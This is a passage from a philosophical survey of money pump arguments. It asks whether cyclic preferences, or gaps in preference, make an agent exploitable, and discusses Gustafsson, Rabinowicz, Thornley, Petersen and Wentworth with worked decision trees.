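At node 1 the waiter offers her A⁻ for A, in effect asking her to give up a penny for nothing. If she refuses, he offers her B for A at node 2. If she refuses again, he offers her C for A at node 3. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps her cup and her penny.

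| Node | If she accepts | If she refuses, she expects to end up with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A | accept C |
| 2 | B | C | accept B |
| 1 | A⁻ | B | accept A⁻ |

At node 3 she would take C, which she prefers to A. At node 2 she would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and would take B. At node 1 she is choosing between A⁻ now and B later, and she takes A⁻, which she prefers. So she pays a penny to keep the cup she already had, knowing exactly which offers would have followed.

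Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that we don't need to predict what she would do after irrationally refusing the penny, because every choice that backward induction recommends in this tree ends the series. For such trees, they need only the weaker assumption that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing at node 1 is rational. Then she reaches node 2 without a mistake and is still rational there. If refusing at node 2 were rational too, she would also be rational at node 3 and would take C. But she would foresee this at node 2, and she prefers B to C, so refusing there is irrational and she would take B. She can foresee that at node 1, and she prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing at node 1 is irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

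Suppose, for instance, she expects that if she turns down the penny, she will then blunder by refusing every offer and so keep A. Since she prefers A to A⁻, turning down the penny would be the right choice. But then she would have made no mistake, and would have no grounds for expecting a blunder.

The proof rules out refusing at node 1, but accepting might be irrational as well. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that we can consistently suppose that accepting is rational, and that it obviously is if the agent expects to take B after refusing. They also explain why the same proof fails for the repeated offers. It would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A⁻, but that depends on her later choices, and we cannot assume that she would make those rationally until we know that accepting was rational.

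The Upfront Money Pump reverses a design from Rabinowicz (2001), *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*. In that design, an agent who starts with A can trade it for B, then B for C, then C for A plus some money. She prefers C to A plus the money, so she would stop at C. Foreseeing that, she would stop at B, and so she never leaves A. She misses out on free money, but nobody takes anything from her. Rabinowicz thought at the time that no exploiter could profit from a tree of this kind, but the Upfront Money Pump shows that one could.

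The same design works on cycles of any length. It can also take any amount of money from some agents. Suppose that, whatever the prices, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A even when the preferred option costs one cent more. The last offer is C for one cent, the offer before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to a first offer of A for $1,000,000.02. At each node she would rather pay one cent more than wait for the next offer, so she accepts the first offer and pays over a million dollars. The series contains about a hundred million offers, and she has to take all of them into account in advance.

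### Pints of ice cream

Dougherty wanted a pump that does not depend on the agent's predictions about herself. In his example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. Mr Whippee announces three exchanges. He will give her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a small sum of her choosing, then a pint of chocolate for one of strawberry, then a pint of vanilla for one of chocolate. If she accepts all three, she again has a pint of each, but less money.

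Jones does better by her own lights to accept each offer, whatever she does about the others. Suppose she is going to accept the second and third. If she refuses the first, she will finish with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. If she accepts it, she will finish with one pint of each flavour and a little less money. Accepting therefore gives her a pint of strawberry in place of a pint of vanilla and the small sum, and she prefers the strawberry. The same reasoning works for each exchange and every combination of choices about the other two, so she doesn't need to trust her future self.

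| Exchanges she accepts | Vanilla | Strawberry | Chocolate | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | keeps it |
| the first | 0 | 2 | 1 | pays |
| the first two | 0 | 1 | 2 | pays |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | pays |

Jones prefers each row of this table to the row above it, and the top row to the bottom one. Her preferences over whole freezers of ice cream therefore also form a cycle, which the pump requires. Dougherty accepts that this limits his argument, which does not apply to someone who has cyclic preferences between single pints but ranks larger collections transitively, or to things that do not come in units, such as professorships. One can doubt that preferences between single pints settle how someone ranks a freezer of several pints, just as Levy doubted that preferences between pairs settle a choice among three options.

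Dougherty must also assume that accepting or refusing one offer does not affect how Jones responds to the others. If accepting the first offer would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she would really be choosing between a pint of each for free and a pint of each at a price. He thinks the assumption holds if her choices leave her later preferences unchanged and she always decides solely on her preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that one choice might still damage her later rationality, so that she perversely turned down an exchange just because she preferred to accept it. Dougherty presents his pump as a complement to the one with repeated offers. Someone with preferences like Jones's who doubts backward induction may still accept his reasoning.

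### Which choice was the mistake?

In the Upfront Money Pump, the coffee drinker can pay the penny (A⁻), refuse once and take B, refuse twice and take C, or refuse three times and keep A. Refusing three times dominates paying the penny, because it gets her the same coffee and she keeps the penny. But no single choice goes against her preferences. At node 1 she expects that refusing would get her B, and she prefers A⁻ to B.

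The critic needs a principle that condemns this result, and Gustafsson relies on the Principle of Unexploitability. Roughly, a rational agent who knows which offers are coming, and who could keep X by declining them all, does not follow a plan that leaves her with a souring of X that she likes less. A broader principle, that a rational agent never ends up with something when she prefers another option she could have had, would not help the critic. The coffee drinker would violate it whichever of the four plans she followed, so the waiter's offers would add nothing to the complaint that a cycle has no maximal option. She can accept Gustafsson's narrower principle and keep her cycle, at least until she meets the waiter. Her preferences and backward induction then require her to pay at node 1, which the principle forbids.

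One objection is that she could not really have kept A. At node 1 she can refuse the penny, but she can't make her later self refuse B and C, and she knows that her later self would not refuse them. If she can't ensure that she will follow a plan, the objection goes, we can't blame her for passing it over. People sensibly pay for this sort of reason. Someone who knows that she would otherwise spend her savings may pay a bank to lock them away, although in one sense she could have left them where they were without paying a fee or spending them.

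Gustafsson agrees that paying at node 1 seems rational given the coffee drinker's preferences. He objects to the structure of those preferences, and points out that she can't secure A because they are cyclic. This is a good answer to the comparison with the saver, who expects temptation to change what she wants. The coffee drinker has the same preferences at every node and makes every choice herself. If her ranking were complete, transitive and unchanging, she would reach her favourite result in any finite tree without chance, because her favourite would be the same at every node.

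But a critic who gives this answer no longer claims that she chose badly at node 1, and must explain why a bad result in this tree makes her preferences irrational everywhere. Gustafsson explains this with a further premise, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. If a combination of preferences would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation. Otherwise, he thinks, whether someone is rational would depend partly on luck, such as which waiters they happened to meet. The principle also answers the objection, which Levy discusses, that money pumpers are too rare to give anyone a general reason to avoid cyclic preferences.

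The drawback is that the argument shows very little about how well people with cyclic preferences actually do. Gustafsson explicitly does not claim that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. A coffee drinker who never meets the waiter loses nothing, and her own preferences don't imply that a failure in one imaginary café counts against them in every real one. She accepts that the penny is a loss, but the critic has to supply the principle by which this possible loss shows that the preferences themselves are irrational.

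David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, suggested a way to do without this principle in Ramsey's case. On his view, someone who is open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, and this is irrational whether or not a bookmaker exploits it. This argument does not carry over to the coffee drinker. She ranks A above B, but she also ranks A below C and C below B. To conclude from the last two rankings that she ranks A below B as well, we would have to assume Transitivity, which the money pump was supposed to give her a reason to accept.

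### Self-regulation

A cyclic agent might also try to avoid the loss by changing how she decides. Under a policy called self-regulation, she avoids, where possible, any move that could lead by permissible choices to a result she would not have picked directly from the results of all her plans. If she follows the uncovered-choice rule, she will not pick A⁻ from a menu that also includes A, B and C. So at node 1 of the Upfront Money Pump she refuses to pay the penny, and she ends up with B.

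Gustafsson's main answer is that the proof for the upfront pump also applies to the self-regulating agent. If she is rational, she will take B at node 2, and she prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing to pay the penny is irrational. But the proof assumes that her preference for A⁻ over B settles what she should do at node 1, which defenders of self-regulation deny. She also has a reason to set that preference aside, because A⁻ is the only one of the four results that is simply a worse version of another. All four are still available at node 1, so she isn't taking account of options she has already lost. The answer will convince only those who already think that an agent should choose between two moves by comparing what she expects each to lead to.

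A pump that works even on agents who regulate themselves would therefore be more persuasive. The philosopher John Cantwell designed one in which the coffee drinker starts with A and picks one of three further choices: A⁻ or B, B⁻ or C, and C⁻ or A. In each, she prefers the cup that costs a penny, though she could have had the same cup for free by another route. Self-regulation can't help her, because she ends up paying whichever of the three she picks. But she may well finish with C⁻, which she prefers to the A she started with, and to earn his penny the waiter may have to give up a cup he would rather have kept. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, who cite Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016) on this point, conclude that the design does not work as an exploitation scheme, because she might end up better off and it is unclear whether anybody profits at her expense.

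Gustafsson's Self-Regulation Money Pump repairs this with a lottery. The coffee drinker starts with a ticket that gives her an equal chance of A, B or C. The waiter offers to let her keep the ticket for a penny, with no further offers. If she refuses, he waits for the draw and then offers to exchange the cup she has drawn for the one she prefers to it, for two pennies. If she would still pay for this exchange, refusing the first offer leaves her with an equal chance of each cup, minus two pennies, while accepting it leaves her with the same chances, minus one penny. She would choose neither of these if she could keep the ticket for free, so she can't avoid both by self-regulation, and it forbids neither. She prefers to lose one penny instead of two, so she pays for the ticket she already had.

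The argument also assumes that she prefers one lottery to another if it offers the same cups at the same odds and every cup costs a penny less. This is hard to deny if she cares about pennies. The pump relies, too, on her exchanging cups after the draw, when only two are still available and she prefers one to the other. An agent who could decide at the start to keep whatever she drew, and then keep it, would pay nothing. That would be resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because one adopted it, even when a fresh look at the remaining options would not require it.

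### What safety from exploitation requires

Even if every agent had to avoid money pumps, it would not follow that every agent had to have orderly preferences. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps. An agent could achieve it by refusing every offer, which would not be sensible. They also formulate a second requirement, maximal opportunism, and show that behaviour can meet both requirements without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive choices that fit an ordering and obey the sure-thing principle (a close relative of Independence), they have to combine maximal opportunism with two further conditions.

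This is consistent with the Upfront Money Pump, which exploits an agent with cyclic preferences only if she also chooses by backward induction. If her choices over a series of offers don't have to follow from her pairwise preferences in that way, she can have cyclic preferences without losing money. Defenders of the pump then have to argue that a rational agent would choose by backward induction.

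Rabinowicz, who designed or helped to design two of the pumps in this section, doubts that they show cyclic preferences to be irrational. He observes that pumps and Dutch books work only on agents whose decision-making is "disunified", meaning that they settle each question separately when it comes up, even if they look ahead. If the bookmaker offered both tickets together, the bettor would see that they cost $1.20 and pay a dollar, and would decline. Likewise, the coffee drinker could look at all four plans in the upfront pump, choose to refuse three times, and treat the matter as closed. Rabinowicz doesn't think rationality requires her to decide this way, because considering everything together is laborious and people often can't bind themselves to their decisions, especially when the choices are spread over time. He therefore takes the money pump to support the conditional advice that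 someone who is going to make her decisions one by one had better not have cyclic preferences.

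## Do gaps in preference lead an agent to choose what it disprefers?

The coffee drinker paid her penny because at every step she strictly preferred the move that led to paying. Someone who can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album may have no cycle of preferences for a waiter to exploit. If her strict preferences are transitive, every finite menu contains at least one option such that she prefers no other option to it. The gaps in her preferences can harm her only over several choices, by leaving her free to make a series of choices with a bad outcome.

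### The single-souring money pump

Suppose she owns the egg (A). A dealer offers to swap it for the album (B). If she refuses, the offers end. If she accepts, he offers her the egg back for the album and a dollar, which would leave her with the egg less a dollar (A⁻). She knows about both offers from the start. She prefers A to A⁻, but she has a gap in preference between A and B and another between B and A⁻. Ruth Chang suggested a decision tree of this kind in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump.

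She can accept the album without going against her preferences, since she does not prefer the egg to it. She can then buy the egg back for a dollar, since she does not prefer the album to A⁻. If she does both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. If she tosses a fair coin whenever she has no preference, she keeps the egg half the time, ends up with the album a quarter of the time, and pays the dollar the remaining quarter.

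If she had been indifferent, the lost dollar would have made her prefer the album, and she would have refused the second offer. In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, the economist Michael Mandler (2009) argues that trades between options an agent is indifferent between never lead to an inferior outcome, but trades across gaps in preference can. He adds that indifference and incompleteness lead to the same behaviour in a single choice.

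The pump is non-forcing, because her preferences permit each step towards the loss but require neither. They also permit her to keep the egg, or to take the album and stop. This makes the pump weaker evidence against her preferences than the Upfront Money Pump is against the coffee drinker's. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, which let us infer a defect in preferences from a loss in one imaginary café, covers only preferences that force someone to violate a requirement of rationality, and hers do not force her to do so here. Gustafsson points out that the pump is also a poor way to make money, because the dealer may end up only swapping an album for an egg.

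But the critic is still right that the egg's owner is free to finish with A⁻ here if she asks at each offer only whether she prefers one of the two options. Someone with complete and transitive preferences who looked ahead would not be free to do so. To rule out A⁻, the owner needs a further rule for choosing across gaps, and the critic can ask whether her own preferences allow her to follow one.

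Gustafsson's own answer is that she should refuse the album. Accepting it can lead to B, which she does not prefer to A, or to A⁻, which she disprefers to A, so it has a possible downside and no upside. He adds that if she did end up with A⁻, she would have reason to regret only her first choice. That was when she gave up something she prefers to what she now has, whereas the second time she gave up only the album. He calls the general rule precautionary backward induction. It forbids a move if some result of that move is dispreferred to some result of the alternative, and no result of the alternative is dispreferred to any result of the move. (The results that count are those she could reach without choosing irrationally later.)

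This demanding rule forbids her to swap the egg for the album even if she is certain that she would then keep the album, and keeping it would not mean giving up anything she prefers to it. Gustafsson acknowledges that this may seem puzzling, but replies that his argument does not rely on any assumption about what she expects to choose. Her precaution does not make her safe either, since he also constructs a forcing pump against agents who take it.

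### Trading only for what one prefers

A simpler way for an agent to keep the dollar is to accept a trade only when it strictly prefers what is offered to what it has. John Wentworth describes such agents in *Why Subagents?*, an essay on modelling a single system as a group of smaller agents. The agent in his example prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or vice versa. Wentworth takes "no preference" here to mean that the agent prefers to keep what it has.

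Wentworth compares this agent to a two-member committee that changes its pizza only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni, whatever else is on the pizza, and the other wants mushrooms. Both agree to add either topping to a plain pizza, but the first vetoes replacing pepperoni with mushrooms, and the second vetoes the reverse. Wentworth argues that a large enough committee, whose members each have a utility function, can represent any preferences over a finite set of options if those preferences contain no cycles. The committee prefers one option to another when every member agrees to the change.

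Such an agent cannot be money-pumped, because every trade takes it to something it strictly prefers. If its strict preferences are transitive, it prefers what it has at the end to everything it held before, so it can't have paid to get back to where it started. The owner of the egg would refuse the album and keep her dollar when faced with the dealer's two offers.

Now suppose the dealer still offers the album (B) for the egg (A), but if she accepts, he will then offer her the egg and a dollar (A⁺) for the album. Following the same rule, she refuses the album because she does not prefer it to the egg. She therefore keeps A, although she could have had A⁺, which she prefers. She will make this mistake every time she follows the rule, whereas someone who tossed a coin would make it half the time.

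Looking ahead doesn't help her. If she accepted the album, her rule would prevent her from exchanging it for A⁺, because she does not prefer A⁺ to B. If she predicts this, she sees the first offer as a choice between A and B, and keeps A.

The dealer has taken nothing from the egg's owner, so this is not a money pump in the usual sense. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* illustrates the difference between losing resources to an exploiter and passing up a certain gain, using trades in peppers and mushrooms. Someone judging the owner's choices by her own preferences can object to both, because she cares about the dollar whether she loses it or fails to collect it.

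The rule also makes her choices look intransitive. She will trade A for A⁺, but she won't trade A for B or B for A⁺. If we read a preference into each choice, we get the cycle A⁺ ≻ A, A ≻ B and B ≻ A⁺. Yet her preferences are not cyclic, and no series of offers can use this apparent cycle to take a dollar from her, because she never makes two of the three exchanges that would require.

In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, Mandler (2005) defends choices like these, arguing that someone with incomplete preferences can choose in ways that look intransitive without ever ending up with an outcome she disprefers. He likewise sees status quo bias, the common tendency to stick with what one has, as a harmless departure from the standard model. The owner of the egg avoids a dispreferred outcome if we compare her result with everything she has held, but not if we compare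 it with everything she could have reached, as the sweetened tree shows.

### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different policy, under which an agent never chooses an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. If the owner of the egg accepts the album in the first tree, she has turned down A, so she must then keep the album rather than take A⁻. She can therefore finish with the egg or the album, but not with A⁻. Unlike precautionary backward induction, the policy allows her to take the album.

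A coffee drinker who tried the same policy would have to act against a strict preference. At the last step of the standard pump, she would refuse to buy back her first cup because she had once given it up for free, even though she prefers A⁻ to B. The egg's owner has a gap between A⁻ and B, so her policy only settles a choice that her preferences left open.

Thornley proves that the policy never conflicts with the strict preferences of an agent like her. Suppose she can take A or go on to a choice between X and Y. The policy makes her act against a preference only if it forbids X, leaving her with Y, and she prefers X to Y. It forbids X only if she prefers A to X, so by transitivity she also prefers A to Y. She would then have foreseen that going on could only lead to something she disprefers to A, so she would have taken A and never faced the choice between X and Y.

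The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows the offers in advance, and that she can use backward induction. Thornley defends the last two assumptions much as Gustafsson does for the money pumps against cyclic preferences.

The transitivity assumption is harder to drop. Suppose an agent prefers A to X and X to Y, but has a preferential gap between A and Y. If she turns down A for the sake of Y, the policy then forbids X, so she must take Y even though she prefers X. The policy therefore defends some agents with preferential gaps, but not all of them.

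Thornley says that the proof is easy to extend to larger trees. The extension requires the agent to look ahead carefully. Suppose she can take A or go on, then take B or go on again, and finally choose between A⁻ and B⁻, with gaps between every version of the egg and every version of the album. She might go on at the second choice because she does not disprefer A⁻ to B, but the policy would then forbid both options at the third choice, A⁻ because she turned down A and B⁻ because she turned down B.

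She can avoid this trap by choosing at the start any plan whose result is maximal among the results of all her plans, and then following it. In this tree she can plan to take A, or to go on once and take B. Everything she can reach later was also available at the start, so she never comes to a point where she could get something she prefers to her plan's result. She therefore never acts against a strict preference or finishes with something she disprefers to an option she turned down. A finite tree without chance always contains such a plan, as long as her strict preferences have no cycles.

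Choosing a plan also solves the sweetened tree, but Thornley's original policy does not. Under that policy, only past choices matter, and the agent hasn't turned anything down when the dealer first offers the album, so she may keep A and miss A⁺. Thornley's broader Caprice Rule fixes this. It represents the agent by a set of utility functions, like the different ways of weighing the egg against the album. She rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result at least as good on every function and better on at least one. She may choose arbitrarily among the rest.

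| Rule | Possible results when A⁻ is on offer | Possible results when A⁺ is on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely across gaps at each offer | A, B, **A⁻** | **A**, B, A⁺ |
| Precautionary backward induction | A | B, A⁺ |
| Trade only for what one strictly prefers | A | **A** |
| Never choose below what one turned down | A, B | **A**, B, A⁺ |
| Caprice Rule | A, B | B, A⁺ |

Bold type marks a result that the owner of the egg disprefers to another she could have had. Of the rules in the table, only the Caprice Rule excludes exactly these results. But it lets her refuse A⁻ after giving up A, and a critic may deny that A should still count once she can no longer get it.

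### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen has proved, more generally, that agents with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable to money pumps if they follow a choice rule he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. An invulnerable agent, in his terms, is both unexploitable and opportunistic. It is unexploitable if no forcing money pump can compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump can leave it free to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

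The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed for choosing from a single menu. The agent first removes every option that it disprefers to some other option. It then removes any remaining option that it ranks equally with one already removed, and repeats these steps until it can remove no more. If the agent's preferences are transitive, the second step never removes anything, and the procedure is the same as ordinary maximisation.

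The second step matters because Bradley does not assume transitivity. He argues that rationality does not require preferences to be complete, and therefore does not require them to be transitive. He requires only Suzumura consistency, which means that an agent who ranks X₁ at least as high as X₂, X₂ at least as high as X₃, and so on down to Xₙ must not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. Suppose an agent prefers B to C, is indifferent between C and A, and has a gap between A and B. These preferences violate transitivity but are Suzumura consistent. Ordinary maximisation permits A, but Strong Maximality forbids it, because A is only as good as C and the agent could have B, which it prefers to C. Bradley proves that Suzumura consistency is necessary and sufficient for Strong Maximality always to permit something. Suzumura consistency excludes both the coffee drinker with a cycle and the one who cares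 only about taste.

Petersen applies the rule to plans. Dynamic Strong Maximality permits a plan at some point in a tree if it meets two conditions:

- the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- no other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

After the egg's owner has accepted the album in the dealer's first tree, keeping the album and buying back the egg both meet the first condition. Only keeping the album meets the second, because taking and keeping it was strongly maximal at the start. Buying back the egg was not, since she could have kept the egg for free.

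Petersen proves that, in a decision tree without chance nodes, a plan the rule permits at the start remains permissible for as long as a Suzumura-consistent agent follows it, and that any plan the rule permits later was also permissible at the start. The agent can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. The result holds even if she chooses naively, without considering whether she will stick to her plan.

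The result also holds for an agent that uses backward induction, provided that the agent has a way to deal with ties and gaps. Petersen has the agent solve the tree separately for each option it might pick at a tie or gap, and then compare the solutions. The dynamic version of Strong Maximality is enough to make this agent opportunistic, but Strong Maximality alone is not. Petersen extends both results to trees with chance events, assuming that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same and that it evaluates a plan by its result in each contingency, weighted by that contingency's probability. For naive choice, he must also assume that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

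The result bears on Wentworth's later change of mind about the pizza committee. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he considers the objection that its members would make contracts with one another until the group's preferences were complete. In the sweetened tree, one member ranks the egg above the album and the other does the opposite, so together they refuse the trade and keep A. But both prefer A⁺ to A, so they would gain by agreeing in advance to accept both trades. Under this agreement, they exchange B for A⁺ as if the committee preferred A⁺, which fills the gap in its preferences.

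Thornley replies that an agent following the Caprice Rule doesn't need the contract. It never keeps A in this tree, so it has nothing to gain by completing its preferences. It also doesn't have to choose like an agent with complete preferences. It may take A⁺ or B from a menu of A, A⁺ and B, and it may take A⁺ or B⁺ from a menu of A⁺, B and B⁺. We can't describe it as indifferent between A⁺ and B, because it would then have to prefer B⁺ to A⁺ and always take B⁺ from the second menu.

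### Offers that come as a surprise

So far the agent has known every offer in advance. Wentworth objects that small decision trees are a poor model of realistic environments, where an agent that plans ahead may still not know which trades it will be able to make.

If the agent can assign probabilities to later offers, Thornley replies by including them in the comparison. Suppose the owner of the egg thinks there is a one-half chance that the dealer will follow the album with the offer of A⁺, and a one-half chance that she would accept it if he did. Taking the album then gives her a ¼ chance of A⁺ and a ¾ chance of B. As before, suppose the egg is worth $500 more to her than the album on one way of weighing them and $500 less on another, and count the album as zero. On the first, keeping the egg is worth $500 and taking the album is worth ¼ × $501, or about $125. On the second, keeping the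 egg is worth −$500 and taking the album is worth ¼ × −$499, or about −$125. The two weighings rank the options differently, so she has a gap between them, and keeping the egg is not a dispreferred plan, as it was when A⁺ was certain to be available.

The dealer may also make an offer that she never considered. If she gives up the egg for the album and the dealer then offers A⁻, she can still refuse it because she remembers turning down A. This part of Thornley's policy needs no foresight. But suppose she gives up the egg expecting the album, and then finds that the album has gone and she must either take A⁻ or buy back the egg for two dollars. The policy forbids both. She would do better to drop the policy and take A⁻, but she still loses a dollar.

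Complete preferences would not have prevented this loss. Someone who preferred the album to the egg would have made the same exchange and the same discovery. Petersen makes this point about unforeseen options in general, arguing that such losses come from what the agent doesn't know, not from gaps in its preferences.

Surprises do let past choices settle later ones. If she turned down A⁺ for the album and the dealer unexpectedly offers her A, she has to refuse it, although she has a gap between A and B. After many such surprises, her choices might look like those of someone with a complete ranking. Petersen proves a limit to this for trees without chance, assuming that preferences are transitive and that the options fall into classes, where the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. If there are n classes, she may still choose arbitrarily among at least n options,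 however many unforeseen offers arrive. With the egg and the album, she can still choose freely between the best version of each.

A designer who chooses an agent's preferences in advance might still have a reason to fill in the gaps, if the agent will not look ahead. Thornley gives an example in which the agent will face one of two decision trees. In both it first chooses between A and B. In the first tree it can later exchange B for A⁺, and in the second it can later exchange A for B⁺, so it makes a mistake if it picks A in the first tree or B in the second. If the trees are equally likely and it picks A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is, so giving it a preference between A and B would not help. If the first tree has a probability of 0.6, the designer could reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.4 by making the agent always pick B. The case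 for completing the agent's preferences therefore depends on which offers the designer expects, and the designer could also reduce the risk by building an agent that looks ahead.

Thornley concedes that a money pump seems to work on a different agent if it doesn't know what offers are coming. This agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It first chooses between A and C for free. If it takes C, it can pay a penny to exchange C for B, and then another penny to exchange B for A. If it knows this in advance, it takes A at the start, because it sees that taking C would end with it paying two cents for A. If it doesn't know, it may take C and then pay for both exchanges, since each gives it something it strictly prefers. Thornley also says he has become less convinced that we should assume advance knowledge of offers when predicting how advanced artificial agents will behave,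 so there may be reason after all to expect them to have transitive preferences.

The concession concerns Transitivity, not Completeness. The agent's strict preferences are not transitive, since A ≻ B and B ≻ C but not A ≻ C. If they were transitive, it would prefer A to C and take A immediately, even with no idea what was coming. Petersen proves that when no chance is involved, no forcing pump works on a Suzumura-consistent agent, even one that treats each offer as the last. Such an agent's preferences only require it to trade for something it strictly prefers, and a chain of such trades can never lead back to a soured version of what it had.

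## May an agent take account of options it has already turned down?

Thornley's policy and his broader Caprice Rule save the egg's owner a dollar because she remembers what she gave up. When the dealer offers to sell her egg back, she compares his offer with keeping the egg for free, an option she turned down and can no longer take. Gustafsson denies that this comparison should affect her decision, and his argument against incomplete preferences depends on that denial.

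### Forgone options and sunk costs

He relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational to choose at some point in a decision tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Once the owner holds the album, she is choosing between the album (B) and the egg less a dollar (A⁻). The principle implies that the same choices are rational for her as for someone with the same preferences who inherited the album and never owned the egg.

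The case for the principle is that a forgone option is like a sunk cost. Suppose someone has paid $50 for a concert ticket that she can't return, and on the night she would rather stay at home. She is $50 poorer whether she goes or not, so the money gives her no reason to go. Likewise, the owner has lost the chance to keep her egg for free whether she now keeps the album or buys the egg back. (Robert Nozick argued in 1993 against always ignoring sunk costs, but Gustafsson thinks a later reply refuted him.)

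Once the concert-goer ignores the $50, she clearly prefers to stay at home, so she acts against her own preference if she lets the money sway her. The owner acts against no preference if she keeps the album because she gave up a free egg, since she has a gap between B and A⁻. If she ignores the egg, she has nothing to settle her choice.

Under Separability, an agent can remember everything, but her memories have no bearing on whether a choice is rational unless the past has changed what she would get from the options that remain. If she had promised her sister to keep the album, for example, selling it would now mean breaking a promise, and she could take that into account.

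### A pump for cautious agents

Gustafsson himself advised precaution, meaning that the owner should refuse the album because accepting it could lead to A⁻. But precaution can't help her if both routes carry the same danger. In a decision tree that Peter Hammond described in 1988, she first decides which of two choices to face next, one between A⁻ and B or one between B⁻ and A. Whichever she picks, she may end up paying for something she could have had for free. Like the dealer's two offers, though, this tree would be a poor way for someone to make money from her.

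He therefore designed the Precaution Money Pump, in which taking precautions leads her to pay. She starts with the egg, and the dealer announces up to four offers. First, she can pay him a dollar to go away, which leaves her with A⁻. If she refuses, she can pay him two dollars instead (A⁻⁻). If she refuses again, she can swap the egg for the album (B). If she refuses that too, she can make the same swap and also pay a dollar (B⁻). Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all four leaves her with the egg and all her money. Her gap between egg and album remains even when either one comes with a dollar or two less.

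| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she might end up with | What precaution requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B⁻ | A | nothing |
| 3 | B | A or B⁻ | accept |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | B | nothing |
| 1 | A⁻ | A⁻⁻ or B | accept |

At the fourth offer she has a gap between A and B⁻, so she might take either. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to B⁻, which she likes less than B, and could not lead to anything she prefers to B, so Precaution requires her to take the album. At the second offer she is then choosing between A⁻⁻ and B, and might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to A⁻⁻, which she likes less than A⁻, and could not lead to anything she prefers to A⁻, so Precaution requires her to pay a dollar for the egg she already had.

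Unlike in the coffee drinker's upfront pump, not every choice that backward induction allows ends this tree, because she may refuse the second offer. Gustafsson shows that he still needs to assume only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, at points she reaches without making a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer is not irrational. She then reaches the second offer without a mistake. If refusing the second is irrational, she will pay two dollars, and she should have foreseen this and paid one. If refusing the second is not irrational, she can do so and reach the third offer without a mistake, where precaution makes her take the album. When she considers the first offer, she must therefore allow that she might either accept or refuse the second, and precaution forbids her to refuse the first. In both cases refusing the first offer is irrational, which contradicts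 the supposition.

If her preferences stay the same despite small changes in money, the dealer can add earlier rounds at higher prices until she pays a large sum to be left alone.

This is a forcing pump, so it avoids the weakness of the dealer's two-offer scheme. Unusually, though, the owner pays a dollar because she might otherwise pay two, even though none of her preferences would ever require her to pay two. The coffee drinker, by contrast, paid her penny because she expected to do something she would strictly prefer to do when the time came. Without the rule of precaution, the owner could refuse all four offers and never act against a preference.

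### Where separability enters

Gustafsson therefore has to argue for the rule. The pump requires only a narrow version, which he derives from four principles. The derivation below applies them to the dealer's original scheme, in which the dealer swaps the album for the egg and then offers the egg back for a dollar.

1. Accepting both offers is an irrational sequence of choices, since it leaves her with A⁻ when she could have kept A.
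2. If someone's beliefs and preferences are not irrational but her sequence of choices is, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
3. By separability, buying the egg back is not irrational, because only B and A⁻ remain and she prefers neither.
4. Whether her first choice is rational does not depend on what she will in fact choose later.

The first choice is at fault under the first three principles if she goes on to buy the egg back. Under the fourth, it is also at fault in cases where she keeps the album.

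Rabinowicz has questioned the second principle. Suppose the owner is undecided between a ranking with the album on top (B ≻ A ≻ A⁻) and another with the album at the bottom (A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B). The first ranking supports giving up the egg, and the second supports buying it back, so neither choice is irrational. But on either ranking, making both trades is worse than keeping the egg, since both put A above A⁻. Gustafsson answers that a requirement on sequences could not guide her unless it ruled something out at some moment, because every choice is made at a particular time. Even if he is right, the requirement could guide her at the second offer, by ruling out the trade that completes the sequence.

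Separability, the third step, is meant to block that answer. Gustafsson considers forward induction, in which the owner assumes that her past choices were rational. If giving up the egg was rational, it can't have been a step towards A⁻, so she should keep the album. He replies that he can't see why the rationality of an earlier choice should matter to her now. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden suggested in 1987 that an agent would escape money pumps by refusing to pay for something if she would then regret having turned it down when it was free. Gustafsson replies that her regret would be about turning it down, which she has already done.

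The complete argument that gaps are irrational combines these four principles with several others.

| Further premise | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | She foresees her choices at every offer she can reach without a mistake |
| Principle of Unexploitability | She must not knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that force a violation in one possible case are irrational in every case |
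| Possibility of the pump | Someone could make her these four offers |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | By stipulation, a gap survives some loss on at least one side |
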